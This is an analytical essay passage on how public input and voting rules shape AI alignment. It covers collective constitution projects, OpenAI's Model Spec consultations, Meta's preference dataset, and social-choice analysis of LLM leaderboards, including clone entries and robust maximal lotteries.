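Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. Saffron Huang and colleagues described the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

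Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting records. The organizers selected statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the shares of each group that agree. With two groups of equal size, a statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other scores 0.38, while one supported by 65 percent of each group scores 0.42. The second statement ranks higher although it has fewer supporters overall. Like Nash welfare, the rule favors broad support over strong support in one group. Its result also depends on how the software draws the groups.

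Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The participants' votes determined which principles entered the public constitution, but not how training would resolve conflicts between them.

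OpenAI asked people about answers instead of principles. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) gives a fuller account. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different behavior. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their choices, scored rubrics and wrote rubrics of their own. Researchers had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

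At 5 to 20 prompts each, 1,000 people produce 5,000 to 20,000 rankings, or 30,000 to 120,000 pairwise preferences. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a reasoning model, rather than using them to fit a reward model. The reasoning model, called the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same four answers based on its reading of the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the ranker's reading of the Spec depends on which model is used, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influences that reading.

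The 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. If it is the share of pairwise preferences on which a participant and the ranker match, a ranker that always sided with the majority would score 80 percent if every pair split people 80 to 20, with a substantial minority on every question. It would also score 80 percent if people were unanimous on 60 percent of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

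OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model proposed new wording, the ranker applied it, and OpenAI kept proposals that raised agreement with participants' rankings. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could infer things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher saw that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

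OpenAI names no voting rule for either method. But if agreement again means the share of matching pairwise preferences, the automated method moves towards the Kemeny rule, since it aims to contradict as few individual preferences as possible. The possible rankings are limited, though, because the wording of a single Spec has to account for the rankings on every prompt, much as shared parameters do in a reward model.

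The public's role was advisory under both methods, and the final step of aggregation was at OpenAI's discretion. Its internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not measure, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the most authority. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it reports changes to the Spec but no measured change in a model's behavior.

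Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Meta found that people's preferences varied more than the answers of 21 language models did. Annotators who see two similar answers may therefore be unable to show what they want, like voters who dislike every option on the ballot. Changing the voting rule can't help, because a rule can only choose among the answers people see. To address this, Meta prompted models for deliberately different answers, as OpenAI did with its three opinions.

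| Project | Participants | Their task | Rule for combining their views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Propose and vote on principles | Group-aware consensus | A research model, and one principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank four answers to each prompt | None named; company reviewers decided | Changes to the Model Spec |
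| Community Alignment (Meta) | People in five countries | Compare deliberately varied answers | Left to whoever trains on the data | A public dataset |

### Leaderboards

Voting theory applies more directly to model leaderboards than to reward models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by their Bradley-Terry scores, taking the uncertainty of those scores into account. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as a common choice for language model leaderboards.

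On a leaderboard, the models are the alternatives and the users are the voters. Each model has its own score, and users can compare the same pair many times, so the conditions of the Borda theorem are easier to meet than in a reward model. When those conditions hold, a model that beats every other model head to head might not rank first.

Clones are a particular concern because developers choose which models to enter. Suppose that model A beats model B in 60 percent of comparisons, and B's developer adds an older version that also loses to A 60 percent of the time. If all pairs are compared equally often, B overtakes A when it beats its own older version more than 80 percent of the time. A single extra entry will rarely be enough, since two versions that do equally well against A would not usually be so unevenly matched against each other. But with five such older versions, B would only need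 to beat each of them more than 64 percent of the time.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider replacing the ranking with a maximal lottery over models, which resists clones. The models with a positive probability form a top tier. But they show that the lottery can change abruptly when the mix of users changes. Their example has three models and two groups of users, and the winner of each contest gets 80 percent of the votes.

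| Contest | Winner among English speakers | Winner among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | Model 1 | Model 1 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | Model 2 | Model 2 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | Model 1 | Model 3 |

If 51 percent of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall, and the lottery always selects model 1, even though 80 percent of Spanish speakers would rather have model 3. At 49 percent, there is a cycle, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent each and model 2 the remaining 1 percent. A two-point drop in English speakers' share of the votes therefore halves model 1's probability.

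Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery that protects against such changes. Let $M^{(k)}$ contain the voting margins within group $k$, and let $w_k$ be the group's share of the votes. The robust lottery $p$ solves

$$\max_p\;\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\;\min_q\;\; p^{\top}\Big(\sum_k w_k M^{(k)}\Big)q$$

where $q$ is the opposing lottery and $\mathcal{W}$ is a set of plausible vote shares. A number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 limits how much of the total vote can move from some groups to others. At $\rho = 0$ the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At $\rho = 1$ any mix is possible, including one in which a single group casts all the votes.

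In the example, with $\rho = 1$, the robust lottery selects model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. It wins at least 40 percent of comparisons in each group against any opponent, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20 percent against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes model 2, even though both groups prefer model 1, because model 2 beats model 3 among Spanish speakers. A conventional ranking cannot show that a model is valuable as a complement to another.

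Khalaf and colleagues then grouped LMArena's votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery always selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, when two voters were drawn at random from different language groups, their groups favored opposite models 42 to 47 percent of the time. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between training and test results also fell, from roughly 6 to 2 percent.

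These groups are crude, because prompt language was the only identifier in the LMArena data. Two English speakers may want different things from a chatbot, and the robust lottery doesn't protect a minority within a language. At $\rho = 1$, the number of people who speak each language also has no effect on the result. (Khalaf and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped voters on another leaderboard, HUMAINE, by ethnicity.) The method produces a shortlist with probabilities rather than a ranking, so it is more useful to a company that can offer several models than to a customer who wants to pick one.

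*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) also tests alternative ways of ranking models, using a simulated population based on LMArena votes. Each prompt category has its own central ranking, produced by a Bradley-Terry fit to that category's votes. The simulation can represent conflict between categories, but the fit removes any cycle within a category before the test begins.

### Whether slow change is reasonable

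Developers have good reasons to keep using Bradley-Terry reward models. If people largely agree, most voting rules choose the same answer. Even when people disagree, Oko and colleagues found that RLHF loses a moderate amount of welfare unless the compared answers differ greatly from the starting model's. Most alternatives require more resources. The tests of Nash learning and of Freedman's jury relied on an AI judge and on simulated people, so they do not show that real users with conflicting preferences would be better off with either method.

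A developer could also argue that it handles the most serious conflicts through written rules. Few people would want annotators' votes to decide whether a model helps build a bomb, and a written rule is easier to criticize than a reward model with billions of parameters. OpenAI gives this as a reason for publishing its Model Spec, which lets outsiders tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake. For matters such as tone, letting users change the default is simpler than finding a fair compromise.

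These arguments do not excuse developers from measuring disagreement. A developer can keep its existing loss and still record who supplied each label and collect several labels for a sample of prompts. This would cost little compared with training a new kind of model, and it would show whether the failures described in the theorems occur in practice. OpenAI published its participants' responses and acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone in some disagreements. But its account gives no figure for how often participants agreed, and it concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, where the choice of voting rule matters least.

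The charge of neglect is stronger for the written rules, because a few people can change them for everyone at once. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or the equivalent documents at other companies. The public-input projects only partly address this objection, because the companies designed the consultations and decided what to do with the results.

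Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected US citizens who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who gather at least 100,000 signatures. Only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts. Companies could still sell other models elsewhere.

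The voting rule would greatly affect which constitutions such a council chose. Suppose that each of 100 members votes for three constitutions and the three with the most votes win. Then 51 members who vote alike could choose all three, however the other 49 voted. Under a proportional rule such as the single transferable vote, those 49 could secure one of the three places if they ranked the same constitution first.
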